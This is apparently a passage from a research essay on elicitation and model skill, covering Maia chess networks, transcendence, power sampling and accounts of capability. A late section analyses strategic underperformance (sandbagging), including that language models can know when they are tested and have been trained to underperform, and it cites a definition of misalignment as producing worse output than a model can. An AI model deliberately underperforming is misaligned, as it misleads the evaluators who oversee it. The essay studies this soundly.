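In one task, the models answered as individual participants, and the researchers compared the models' distribution of answers with the real one. On average, 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have to move to another option to match the survey, compared with 37% to 46% for the post-trained models. The base models were closer in every comparison, but on this measure they were hardly better than an equal split among the four options. They did better on a measure that also counts how far an answer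 is from the right one on the scale.

The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. When the models had to state the percentages directly instead of playing participants, the post-trained ones were generally more accurate.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model may be simulating an assistant who is simulating a participant, and that this narrows the range of its answers. They also mention the simpler possibility that post-training makes outputs less varied in general.

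These results concern opinions rather than skill. A survey question about the economy has no correct answer, so training a model to be correct does not conflict with playing the role. The base model's advantage might be larger on maths questions, which do have correct answers. But post-training may not be the only obstacle. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* suggests that models sound like experts because they learned from solutions that experts wrote, such as textbook proofs. If so, base models would have much the same problem, because they learned from the same text.

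*SimBench* (2025) tests how well models simulate groups of people. Base models were more accurate on questions where people's answers varied widely, and instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people mostly agreed. A class agrees on the answer to an easy question, but its answers to a hard one are often spread over several wrong options. If the pattern also holds for exams, base models should be better than instruction-tuned models at imitating weak students on the questions those students get wrong. Testing this would require giving both versions of a model the same exam and the same descriptions of students.

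### Telling a model that it is an expert

Telling a base model that the author is an expert changes what it should predict. An assistant already tries to give correct answers, so the same statement should have less effect. Recent test results are mostly consistent with this.

*Cognitive Enhancement* (2026) compared ordinary and role-playing prompts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Role-playing changed accuracy in high-school psychology by −1.1 to +2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Across other subjects, the changes for a single model ranged from −6.0 to +6.5 points. Some of these exams have only about 100 questions, so a six-point change may come from six questions. Gains and losses of this size would be expected if the role made little difference overall.

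*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) told models to answer as weak, average or strong students. The instructions changed the models' accuracy only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

Dong and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Increasing α from 0 to 1 for the strong student raised one model's score from 95.0% to 96.5% and lowered the other four models' scores by 1 to 8 points. This is weak evidence about expert prompts because amplification can itself harm performance, and a strong maths student is not necessarily better than a helpful assistant.

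*Persona Switch* (2026), however, reports that role-play prompts improve some answers but not others. At each step, its method generates output with and without the role and keeps whichever the model is more confident about, which raised accuracy by up to 5.13%. Some of this gain could come from having two attempts to choose from. A researcher could measure the role's contribution by comparing this method with one that chooses between two attempts without a role.

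### What a failed imitation shows

Training towards correct answers may stop an assistant from passing for a novice. The assistant may also not know what novices get wrong, or it may unintentionally show its own ability while playing the role. Each explanation predicts different errors.

If training towards correctness is the main obstacle, an assistant should make too few mistakes, but those it makes could still be realistic. Its base model should come closer to the right number. The simulated fifth-graders with near-perfect scores fit the prediction of too few mistakes, as do the Qwen models that solved about 90% of problems in the role of a weak student. But none of these studies tested the corresponding base models.

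An assistant that knows little about novices might make the right number of mistakes but on the wrong questions, or choose wrong answers that few students would give. If so, describing real misconceptions to it should help a lot. Keramati and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 produced an unrealistic mix of programming bugs on its own but a realistic one when the prompt described common errors and how often they occur.

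Asking models how hard questions are tests this knowledge without requiring them to make mistakes. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* compared models' difficulty rankings with rankings based on people. According to The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding*, the average correlation was below 0.50, with 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Combining 14 models raised it to about 0.66. A model that can't tell which questions students find hard will probably get different questions wrong than students do, even if it makes mistakes when asked.

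If a model's actual ability affects how it plays a weaker role, its errors should be inconsistent. A simulated pupil might answer 26 to 52 − 38 but borrow correctly in the next problem, or give a wrong answer after an explanation that only an expert could write. The clearest example so far is Qwen3-coder, which dropped the misconception halfway through its reasoning. Training towards correctness could also cause such a lapse, so the two explanations can overlap.

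An assistant that fails to imitate a novice may still be able to lower its score. Olmo solved 19% of the maths problems when told to be a weak student, and any model that knows the right answers can get a low score by avoiding them. Imitating a particular novice is harder because the assistant must also know which problems that novice would get wrong.

One experiment could help separate the explanations. A researcher would ask a base model and its post-trained version to estimate what share of students choose each answer on an exam, then have both models play those students. If the post-trained model estimated accurately but its simulated students scored too high, its ignorance about novices could not be the main problem. If only the base model's students scored realistically, post-training would be the likely cause. If both models' students scored realistically but applied misconceptions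 to some problems and not to others of the same kind, and real students were more consistent, leaking ability would be the better explanation.

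## Can a predictor outperform everyone it learned from?

A model can perform below its ability even when it isn't imitating anyone weak. When its moves are sampled at temperature 1, it makes errors about as often as people do. If good players blunder 5% of the time in some kind of position, an accurate model of good players will too. Always choosing the most probable move removes many of these errors, and can make the model stronger than any of the players it learned from.

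The developers of the first Maia models noticed this early on. They had trained each of the nine networks on 12 million games from one narrow range of ratings, as the University of Toronto CSSLab (2020) describes. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, report that each network plays above the ratings it learned from. They compare the 1100 network to a committee of 1100-rated players whose personal mistakes tend to average out. In one slow game on Lichess, that network had a rating of 1582. (Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, so the gap is not exactly 482 points.)

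### Why sampling at temperature 1 can't beat the best author

*Transcendence* defines the effect precisely. It considers k authors, f_1 to f_k, each of whom produces outputs with certain probabilities. A reward grades every output in every situation, and R(f) is an author's average reward over a set of test situations. A predictor *transcends* its data if

R(predictor) > max_i R(f_i),

which means that it must beat the best author, not just the average one.

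The paper assumes that all the authors face the same situations and contribute equally to the data in each. The predictor has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities. Log loss then leads it to the plain average of the authors' probabilities. If it samples from this average at temperature 1, its expected reward is the average of theirs:

R(predictor) = (1/k) Σ_i R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

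An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so under these assumptions the predictor can at most equal the best author.

This argument fails at lower temperatures because the sampler no longer chooses outputs in proportion to the average. As the temperature approaches 0, the reward approaches that of always choosing the most probable output. The paper therefore proves that all sufficiently low temperatures beat the best author if and only if always choosing the most probable output does.

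For example, suppose three players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make one particular error that the other two never make. Averaging their move probabilities gives 40% for the best move and 20% for each of the three errors. At temperature 1, the predictor picks the best move 40% of the time, like each of the players. This rises to 57% at temperature 0.5, 84% at 0.25, and 100% if the predictor always picks the most likely move.

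But if all three players make the same error, the average gives that error a probability of 60%. The predictor is then right only 16% of the time at temperature 0.25, and it is always wrong if it takes the likeliest move. A low temperature favors the move with the highest average probability, so it helps only where that move is the best one.

A vote can help even with one author. Someone who knows the best move but sometimes picks a move at random will still choose the best move most often, so a low temperature removes the random moves. A vote can also combine specialists. If each author is perfect in one kind of situation and guesses at random in the others, the guesses are divided among many outputs, and the specialist's answer is the most common.

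Different chess players make some of the same errors. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player makes a severe blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than 25% of the time. A vote among players would keep many of these predictable blunders and remove those more particular to individual players.

### Chess models trained only on weaker players

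To test the theory, the researchers trained three networks with 50 million parameters on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data was the text of the games, without ratings. Each network played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They exceeded their training players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players up to 1500 did not exceed its training players at any temperature tested.

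The improvement came mostly from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the first network, the researchers compared its nearly deterministic, low-temperature moves with moves it would have drawn at temperature 1 in the same positions. The lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This would be expected if weak players play reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways.

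The researchers attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player is not just a 2000 player who makes slips. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, moves varied most in the games of players rated up to 1000 and least in those of players rated up to 1500.

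This only modestly supports their explanation. Most positions after the opening never recur, so the measure misses much of the middle of the game. It also counts a choice between two good moves as diversity, although that kind of diversity doesn't improve the result of a vote.

The networks may also have reached the limit of their ability. Karvonen's larger Chess-GPT, which is the same size, played at only about 1450, although the players in its training data had higher ratings on average. If networks of this size can't play much better than 1500 from the text of a game, the third network could not have outperformed the players it learned from, however diverse their errors were. Training a much larger network on the same games would help distinguish the two explanations.

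In a simpler experiment in the paper, five simulated authors sorted data points into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the correct rule. The model that learned from them could represent the correct rule exactly. It beat the best author when the authors' rules differed widely and the temperature was low, so diversity does matter when the model's ability isn't the limit.

The comparison with a vote is also looser in chess than in the theory. After about 15 moves, almost every position is new, so the network must estimate what the players in the data would do from similar positions. A vote also can't select a winning idea that none of the players ever finds. The researchers stress that they have shown only the removal of errors, which is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

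### When authors write about what they know

The proof gives every author equal weight in every situation, whereas the mixture formula lets the weights depend on the context. *Transcendence* leaves context-dependent weights to later work, but notes that they might allow a predictor to outperform the authors it learned from without a low temperature. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how they can do this.

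Suppose player A finds the best move in 90% of endgames and 50% of openings, and player B does the reverse. Each is right 70% of the time overall. If both contribute equally to the data on each phase, a predictor at temperature 1 is also right 70% of the time. But if A supplies 80% of the endgames and B supplies 80% of the openings, the predictor is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in each phase, so it outperforms both players overall.

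For two authors a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both at temperature 1 requires

E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) · (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0.

Here r_x is an author's expected reward in situation x, g is the share of the records of x that come from that author, and E is the average over the test situations. Roughly, each author must contribute a larger share of the records where they are better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because one author may be so much better overall that giving the other any weight loses more reward than it gains.

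Inferring skill also changes how much weight the predictor gives each author, but it can't make the predictor outperform all of them when skill is a single scale. If one player is better than all the others in every position, the best weighting puts all the weight on that player, and at temperature 1 the predictor can only match them. To outperform that player, it needs authors with different strengths or a way to remove errors.

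Abreu and colleagues tested several ways a model might outperform the authors it learned from, using simulated authors who wrote about fictional people and places. In the first test, 100 authors each knew 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on their writing and was over 80% accurate when it always chose the most likely output. At temperature 1, a model's accuracy stayed close to the share of facts a single author knew.

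In the second test, authors specialized and wrote more often about their own subjects. With enough authors, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each author knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model appears to have chosen the most likely answer here too, so voting may have contributed to the result.

The third test used questions that no single author could answer, because each combined two facts from different authors' subjects. A model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. More varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly. That step splits the question into two that different authors could answer, so the model can give correct answers that a vote among the authors would never produce.

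### Favouring likely whole answers

A chess move is a single decision, but a written answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and a low temperature applies to each token separately. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, instead favour answers that are likely as a whole. They aim to draw each complete answer with a probability proportional to

p(answer)^α,

where p is the model's own probability for the whole answer and α is 4 in their main tests.

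Sharpening one token at a time can favor wrong answers even when sharpening whole answers favors the correct one. With the numbers from the three players, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 40% and three wrong answers have 20% each, but all three wrong answers begin with the same token, which therefore has a probability of 60%. At temperature 0.25, the sampler compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ for the first token, so it starts the correct answer only 16% of the time. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4⁴ with 3 × 0.2⁴, so it gives the correct answer 84% of the time.

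Nobody can add up p^α over every possible answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point, rewrites everything after it, and keeps one of the two versions based on their probabilities. It repeats the rewriting step ten times per block, which produces about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It uses no further training and no information about which answers are right.

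The table shows the share of problems solved in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column shows results for the same models after reinforcement learning, which here means further training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Low temperature | Whole answers sharpened | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
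| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

(Karan and Du call all three base models, but the third is post-trained.)

Without any change to their weights, the two Qwen models came within 4 percentage points of their scores after reinforcement learning. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) takes such results as strong support for the view that the reasoning ability people credit to reinforcement learning is largely latent in the base model. The results do show that the base models could solve many more of these problems than their samples at temperature 1 suggested. Low temperature alone accounted for most of the gain, with 19.4 of the 25.2 points for the first model and 13.0 of the 20.8 for the second.

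Whole-answer sharpening may not even explain the rest. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the existing programs do not reach their target distribution. One of these, the faster method from *Power-SMC* (2026), solved 70.6% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, while a simpler method that repeatedly kept the most likely of several partial answers solved 70.0%. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, its answers became very short. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, so the most likely answer may stop too soon.

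The same study compares the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with its post-trained version. The base version's score rose from 39.0% with ordinary sampling to 63.1% at low temperature and 70.6% with Power-SMC. The post-trained version's score rose only from 73.1% to 75.4% at low temperature and 76.9% with Power-SMC. Post-training had probably already concentrated the model's probabilities on good answers, so the randomness of ordinary sampling lowered its score much less.

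Sharpening also helps less when the model rarely finds a correct line of reasoning. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method with Qwen3-4B-Base on 90 problems from the AIME, a harder mathematics contest. The model solved 10.0% of them, the same as with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. Across all the contest problems tested, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

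Favouring the most likely text can reverse the result of a majority vote. Suppose that the text with a probability of 40% now leads to a wrong answer, and the three texts with 20% each are different ways to reach the right one. A vote on final answers favours the right answer by 60 to 40, but sharpening raises the wrong answer's probability to 84%. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) compared votes among eight ordinary samples with votes among sharpened ones. Sharpening lowered accuracy in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

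### Noisy sampling and imitation of a weak author

Noisy sampling and a low estimate of the author's skill can both make a model perform below its ability, but they need different remedies. Lowering the temperature reduces the noise, while changing the context, the rating input or the activations can raise the estimate. When the model infers a weak author, lowering the temperature can make its play worse, as in the earlier example of the strong and weak players.

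Learning more about the author can also make the vote fail. In the example with three personal errors, the most likely move is always right as long as the model can't tell the players apart. But if earlier moves show that the author is the first player, the model gives the best move a 40% probability and that player's error 60%, so the most likely move is always wrong. This happens once the model assigns a probability of more than two-thirds to one player.

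Some of the earlier experiments measure one cause without the other. When Acher raised the temperature of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it lost rating points because its sampling became noisier. The blunders that Jiao and colleagues studied were Maia-2's top choices, so a lower temperature could not have prevented them. In the Codex experiment, the temperature was the same after buggy and correct examples, so noise alone can't explain the difference in results.

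The ratings in *Transcendence* may reflect both causes. When the network plays a whole game at low temperature, its own earlier moves become part of the context. Those moves contain fewer blunders, so the player looks stronger, which may also improve the later moves. This effect could explain only part of the first network's rise to about 1500, because that network learned only from players rated 1000 or below.

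## Does such a network have a skill level of its own?

Maia-2 has no default strength. It needs a rating to choose a move, and the same weights play better or worse depending on that rating. Chess-GPT takes no rating, but it starts each game by predicting the moves of the mix of players in its training data. Since neither network has a neutral setting, any skill level of their own has to be defined in some other way. There are at least four proposals.

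### Skill belongs to the character

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the researcher janus at the AI safety company Conjecture, compares a model like GPT to the laws of physics. A prompt is like the starting state of a physical system, and each sampled token moves the system forward one step. The resulting text can contain people who make plans, pursue goals and play chess well or badly. On this view, the model itself doesn't play chess, just as the laws of physics don't, so it has no skill level of its own to measure.

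Janus supports this by arguing that training with log loss doesn't reward a model for getting its characters what they want. A model can therefore become a better predictor without its characters becoming more effective, just as a better weather model doesn't produce better weather. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) takes a similar view of chatbots, and suggests applying words such as "knows" and "believes" to the character the chatbot plays, not literally to the underlying model.

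The account easily explains weak play, but it still requires the network to have some property of its own. Janus writes that a predictive model can simulate agents with any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". That upper bound limits which characters the network can produce, so it must be a property of the network rather than of any character. Karvonen's two networks illustrate the bound. Both learned from the same games, so they had the same players to imitate, but the larger one scored 20 percentage points more from the normal starting position.

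Much of what limits a chess network is specific to chess, such as whether it can detect a fork. Someone who denies that the network has a skill level of its own could reply that a limit is not a skill, just as the size of a stage limits which plays a theatre can put on but is not an acting ability. The dispute is partly about words, but the ability to detect a fork is closer to a player's skill than to the size of a stage.

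Another argument for the character account is that the network only predicts, so it can't also be a player. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects that this confuses levels of description. A language model predicts tokens at the same level at which a human brain predicts what its senses will register next, and the model may do more at other levels, as the brain does. A person who learned chess by guessing the next move in newspaper columns would still be able to play it.

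### Skill is what modest elicitation can draw out

Chen and colleagues wanted to say that Codex wrote buggier code than it could, so they needed a test of what it could do. An appendix to their paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough to show that a model is capable of a task X:

- Someone can get the model to do X by changing the prompt, by training it further on much less data than its original training used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that uses latent abilities and doesn't add new ones.
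- Some other task Y requires doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

Karvonen's skill vector is an example of model surgery. Under the second condition, a researcher can infer an ability without seeing it. For instance, a program that can reliably force checkmate in two moves must be able to recognize checkmate.

The same appendix defines a model as misaligned if it produces B when the user would prefer A, and it can both produce A and tell when the user wants A and when B. Chen and colleagues inferred from Codex's success after correct examples that it could write better code. They didn't test whether it could tell what the user wanted, but assumed that it would be easy to train Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code.

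These conditions can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a better method might succeed. Their limit on extra training data also doesn't clearly separate eliciting an ability from teaching it. Maia-2 learned from more than 150 million games. A million games by Stockfish would be less than 1% of that, but they could teach Maia-2 ideas that few of the people in its training data ever used. Conversely, a model might need thousands of examples just to learn the desired answer format.

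### Skill is what the network would do if it tried

A strong player who deliberately loses to a child is still a strong player, because they weren't trying to win. This reflects a long-standing idea in philosophy, that someone who would succeed at a thing if they tried is able to do it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) builds on this idea.

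To avoid assuming that a network has a will, one definition of ability replaces trying with a condition about explanation. On this definition, a model is able to do a task if, under some conditions, its output reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. The model here means the architecture and parameters (its weights). The prompt and the temperature are background conditions, which can change how well the model performs but not what it is able to do, just as poor lighting can stop an expert from spotting a forged vase without making them less expert.

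Harding and Sharadin suggest a behavioural test of whether an output is directed at a task. The output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant does. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34. It was following the instruction, so its answer is no evidence that it can add. An evaluator should discard such outputs and calculate the success rate from the rest.

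They contrast their account with a simpler one, which they believe most machine learning practitioners use. On that account, a model can do a task if it does so reliably under at least some conditions. A model that had memorized the answers to a test would meet this standard, but it would fail theirs once the evaluator asked questions it hadn't seen.

The behavioural test applies to Carlini's puzzles, in which an implausible game led to the same position as the real one. The history almost never affects which move is best, so a model directed at finding the best move should give the same answer after either game, but OpenAI's model often did not. By this test, many of its moves were not directed at finding the best move, and the evaluator should not count those failures against its ability.

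But the model may have failed because it lost track of the board. That would be a real limit on its ability, which the test would wrongly discount. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behaviour may not settle which explanation is best, and that a researcher may need to look inside the model.

Another problem with their definition is that a program that never tries to win meets it trivially, because it never tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin reduce this problem by treating the evidence as weak when only a narrow range of outputs passes the test. The definition is still hard to apply to predictors, because it is unclear whether predicting a grandmaster's move counts as trying to find a good one.

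### A profile instead of a level

The fourth proposal is to stop looking for a single level and report how performance varies. If P(c, e) is the model's performance in context c after elicitation effort e, then the best performance available for a given effort is

L(e) = max_c P(c, e).

Here c includes any rating input and the sampling method, and e covers the work of steering the model or training it further. On this account, a claim about a model's ability is shorthand for a claim about some part of the function P.

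Suppose network A plays at 1400 with an ordinary prompt, 1900 with the best prompt anyone has found, and 1950 after light training. Network B plays at 1700, 1750 and 2100 under the same conditions. B is stronger with an ordinary prompt, A with the best known prompt, and B again after light training. According to the profile account, there is no further fact about which network is really the better player.

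This has the advantage of making evaluators state their conditions. Its weakness is that nobody can test every context and method, and people talk about ability partly to predict the results of tests they haven't run. For example, knowing that a network evaluates positions well would give them a reason to expect that a new form of steering might improve its play, while a list of past scores wouldn't.

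If better prompts, steering and light training all lead to about the same rating, calling that rating the network's skill does little harm. If L keeps rising with effort, any single number for its skill is somewhat arbitrary.

### What the accounts say about Maia-2

Under the character account, skill levels belong to the 11 players Maia-2 simulates, not to Maia-2 itself. More exactly, each combination of player and opponent has a skill level, because the opponent's rating also has a small effect on the moves.

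On the elicitation account, Maia-2 is at least as strong as it is at its best setting, since changing the rating is about the mildest form of elicitation. That setting's name, "2000 and above", doesn't measure how well Maia-2 plays. The first Maia networks played above the ratings they were trained on, and Allie played below its setting of 2500.

Jiao and colleagues' retraining experiment doesn't raise this lower bound, because the correct answers were moves that Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting.

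The conditional account leads to about the same level for a different reason. At a setting of 1100, the best explanation of a blunder is that Maia-2 is predicting the move of a player rated 1100. The evaluator should therefore discard the blunder, because it isn't a failed attempt to find the best move. At the highest setting, the move predicted for the player is usually also a good move.

Predicting a strong player's move and playing well differ in positions where strong players usually go wrong. If Maia-2 makes the same mistakes there, its output is probably aimed at prediction even at its strongest setting. A strict evaluator would then have to excuse those mistakes too, and might rate Maia-2 above the level it has played at on any setting. It seems more sensible to treat predicting a strong player as an attempt to play well. The conditional account then gives Maia-2 the strength of its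 best setting.

Harding and Sharadin would say that if a website offered only Maia-2's 1100 setting, the model would keep its general ability to play better but would lack that ability as deployed on the site. They make the same distinction for a language model behind a perfect content filter.

The profile account would report Maia-2's strength at every setting and after every intervention, without choosing one as its own.

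No account makes 1100 Maia-2's own level, even though Maia-2 can play at that setting indefinitely. The original Maia network for 1100 might choose the same moves as Maia-2 does at 1100, and the character account would then describe the two players identically. But Maia-2 can play better if someone changes its rating input, which the older network doesn't have. Anyone who wants to know what the networks could do in other circumstances would need to know about this difference between them.

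Search makes it less clear how much skill belongs to the network itself. Allie's rating against strong opponents was much higher when it searched ahead, using a program that calls the same network many times and combines the results. Harding and Sharadin suggest that anything evaluators keep fixed across all tests should count as part of the model, and that complex additions can make it a new model. Zhang and colleagues also tested Allie's network without search, so on that principle the higher rating belongs to a system that includes the network, not to the network itself.

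### Does predicting a player take more skill than the player has?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (April 2023) that predicting what someone will write can take more ability than writing it. He was answering an argument people sometimes make, that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than people because people wrote the text.

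One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. A person can write a line by choosing 101 and 103, multiplying them, and putting 10,403 first. A model predicting the line sees 10,403 and has to find its factors. For large primes, multiplying is easy and factoring is far beyond any known method. The writer doesn't have to factor the product because they chose the primes first.

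The same is true of a news report, whose writer already knows what happened. Some text also takes hours to write, while the model has only a fixed amount of computation for each token.

Yudkowsky then applies the argument to mistakes. An actress who knew you well enough could predict your mistakes and make them on stage when playing you, but that wouldn't mean she was as error-prone as you are. This much is clearly right, and Maia-2 is an example.

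*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also makes the stronger claim that the task of GPTs is harder than being a human. Later reviewers disagreed about this step. One thought the conclusion was correct but the reasoning didn't support it. Others took the claim to mean only that log loss keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. This weaker claim is hard to dispute, and it is enough to answer people who think human text sets a ceiling on a model's ability.

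The difficulty of perfect prediction doesn't show how capable any actual network is, because every real predictor is imperfect. One reader compared prediction to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you receive your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time.

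The argument is weakest for the errors of weak players. Some are random slips, which nobody can predict individually, and others follow simple habits. If beginners usually capture any undefended pawn, a network can predict that they will take a poisoned one even if it hasn't worked out why the capture loses or what the best move is.

Knowing the best move would still improve the forecast a little. Suppose that a position offers a poisoned pawn and 20 other legal moves, one of which is best. Beginners take the pawn 70% of the time, find the best move 10% of the time, and play one of the other 19 moves 20% of the time. A predictor that knows the habit but not the best move gives the capture 70% and each of the other 20 moves 1.5%. A predictor that also knows the best move can give it 10% and each of the remaining 19 about 1.05%. This reduces the average log loss by

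0.1 ln(0.1/0.015) + 0.2 ln(0.0105/0.015) ≈ 0.12 nats.

Now suppose strong players take the pawn 10% of the time, find the best move 80% of the time, and play something else the other 10%. By the same calculation, knowing the best move reduces the loss by 2.09 nats, about 18 times as much.

Learning which moves are good therefore helps a network somewhat in predicting beginners' games, but in this example it helps much more in predicting strong players' games. Maia-2 probably learned to find good moves mostly by predicting people who found them. A network that predicts only beginners might predict them well with much less knowledge of chess.

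A network that knows more than the author may not use that knowledge for every prediction. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano distinguishes thinking in order to predict a person from thinking by predicting a person. For example, a model could work out how a news story will end and use the answer to predict the text, or it could reach an answer by predicting the steps of a person's reasoning about the story.

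### Is a stronger player holding back?

A network that can play well might play badly for three reasons. In *altered computation*, the rating or inferred skill changes what the network computes about the position, so at a low setting it never finds the strong move. In *late selection*, the network finds the strong move at every setting, but the rating affects whether it chooses that move. In *strategic underperformance*, a goal-directed process inside the network chooses weak moves because playing badly serves its goal.

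Only strategic underperformance counts as holding back in the ordinary sense. In late selection, the network scores another move higher than the strong one, but it has no reason to avoid the strong move.

| Mechanism | What a low-rating network should contain | What should restore strong play | When weak play should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered computation | Facts about the board, but not the strong move | Changing the computation before the last steps | When the author seems stronger |
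| Late selection | The strong move, in a form that marks it as strong | Changing only the last steps | When the author seems stronger |
| Strategic underperformance | The strong move, and what playing badly would achieve | Changing the goal or the expected benefit | When playing badly no longer helps |

The best evidence that such a network selects moves to match a skill level late in its computation comes from Maia-2. Jiao and colleagues trained an output layer only at the highest skill setting, and it also found most of the best moves at the lowest setting. Amplifying the right features improved the moves even with the original output layer. Karvonen similarly hypothesizes that Chess-GPT's estimate of skill affects its choice among candidate moves near the end of its computation.

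However, a list of candidate moves need not be ranked by strength, so the strong move could be on it without the network having identified it as strong.

The order of the layers is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Karvonen's skill probe was most accurate at the last layer of the trained networks, but it also became more accurate in deeper layers of networks with random weights. Karvonen calls this peculiar and doesn't explain it, so at least part of the trend may be unrelated to when a trained network estimates skill. The 16-layer network's representation of the board also doesn't reach its highest accuracy until about layer 12. That leaves only four layers to rank the moves using that representation and then adjust the choice for skill, unless the ranking begins earlier from a less accurate one.

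Karvonen's experiments on the network's internal board show what more direct evidence would look like. He found a piece that the network was about to move, erased it from that board without changing the game record, and checked whether the network's moves were legal with the piece gone. For the larger network, the share of legal moves rose from 40.5% to 92% after the change, so the network does use its internal board to choose moves. Nobody has yet found a representation of "the strong move here" in a network playing as a beginner, erased it, and shown that the network's predictions change.

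The design of Maia-2 favours the altered computation explanation, because the rating enters in the transformer blocks and not in the output layer. Late selection is still possible, but it would have to happen inside the blocks. Two findings also fit altered computation. Litman found that some later attention heads in Maia-3 contribute less at low ratings, and Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's evaluation of a position is harder to read at low ratings.

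The poor transfer between the retrained output layers also supports this. The layers mostly did worse than the original on concepts they weren't trained on. If the activations at a low rating marked the strong move in some general form, a layer trained on threatened knights could learn to read that mark and would then do well on positions about pins or forks. If each layer instead learned to use only one kind of knowledge, as Jiao and colleagues believe, Maia-2 at a low setting may contain the knowledge needed to find the strong move without having combined it.

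The result isn't decisive, because each layer may have learned a shortcut even though a general mark was present. A fairer test would train one output layer on many concepts together and try it on concepts left out of training. The result would favour late selection if the layer did well on those concepts and altered computation if it did poorly.

Both mechanisms could also operate in the same network. Maia-2 might represent a direct threat equally well at every rating but give it less weight when predicting beginners' moves, and work out a long combination only when predicting experts' moves. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't show that using retained knowledge differently is the only mechanism. Their 172 concepts cover only facts about the current board, and late selection seems most plausible for facts of that kind.

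Maia-2 almost certainly doesn't underperform strategically. It receives a position and two ratings, keeps no memory between moves, and has no information about who is testing it or why. It has had no opportunity to learn that losing could be useful, because its training never involved playing out a game and getting feedback on the result. Janus makes the same point about GPT, whose original training involves predicting existing text, without feedback on the consequences of text the model generates.

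This conclusion comes from Maia-2's inputs and training, not from the probes or the retrained layers, because those would give similar results for a network that was hiding its strength. Jiao and colleagues state that their experiments don't show that the weaker outputs are deliberate concealment. They also don't claim that language models use the same mechanism as Maia-2.

The case for strategic underperformance is stronger for language models. Their prompts can describe who is testing them and what will happen if they do well. Many also receive further training that rewards the results of their actions, so the point about GPT's original training doesn't apply to them. Researchers have deliberately trained language models to underperform, which shows that they can do so, but not that they would without such training.

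Strategic weak play can also come from a character. A language model that continues a story about a chess hustler might write poor moves while the stakes are low and excellent ones after the opponent raises the bet. The goal belongs to the hustler, and the model may only be predicting the story accurately. But the poor moves would depend on the stakes, not on the hustler's skill, and the model would also need enough chess skill to make the deliberate losses convincing. Raising the stakes in the story while keeping the earlier moves the same would help distinguish the hustler from a beginner, because the hustler's play should improve much more.

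## How much can default outputs understate what a model can do?

A model that keeps finding winning moves in new positions has the ability to find them. If it keeps missing them, it may lack the ability, or the prompt, rating or sampling method may have failed to bring it out. Good results are therefore stronger evidence about ability than bad ones, although a model can also guess correctly or repeat an answer from its training data or prompt.

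A failure to elicit an ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it when the method works reliably on models that have it. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have an ability, and uses a method that succeeds on 80% of models that have it and never on models that lack it. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 17%. If the method succeeded on only 20% of models that have the ability, the probability would fall only to 44%.

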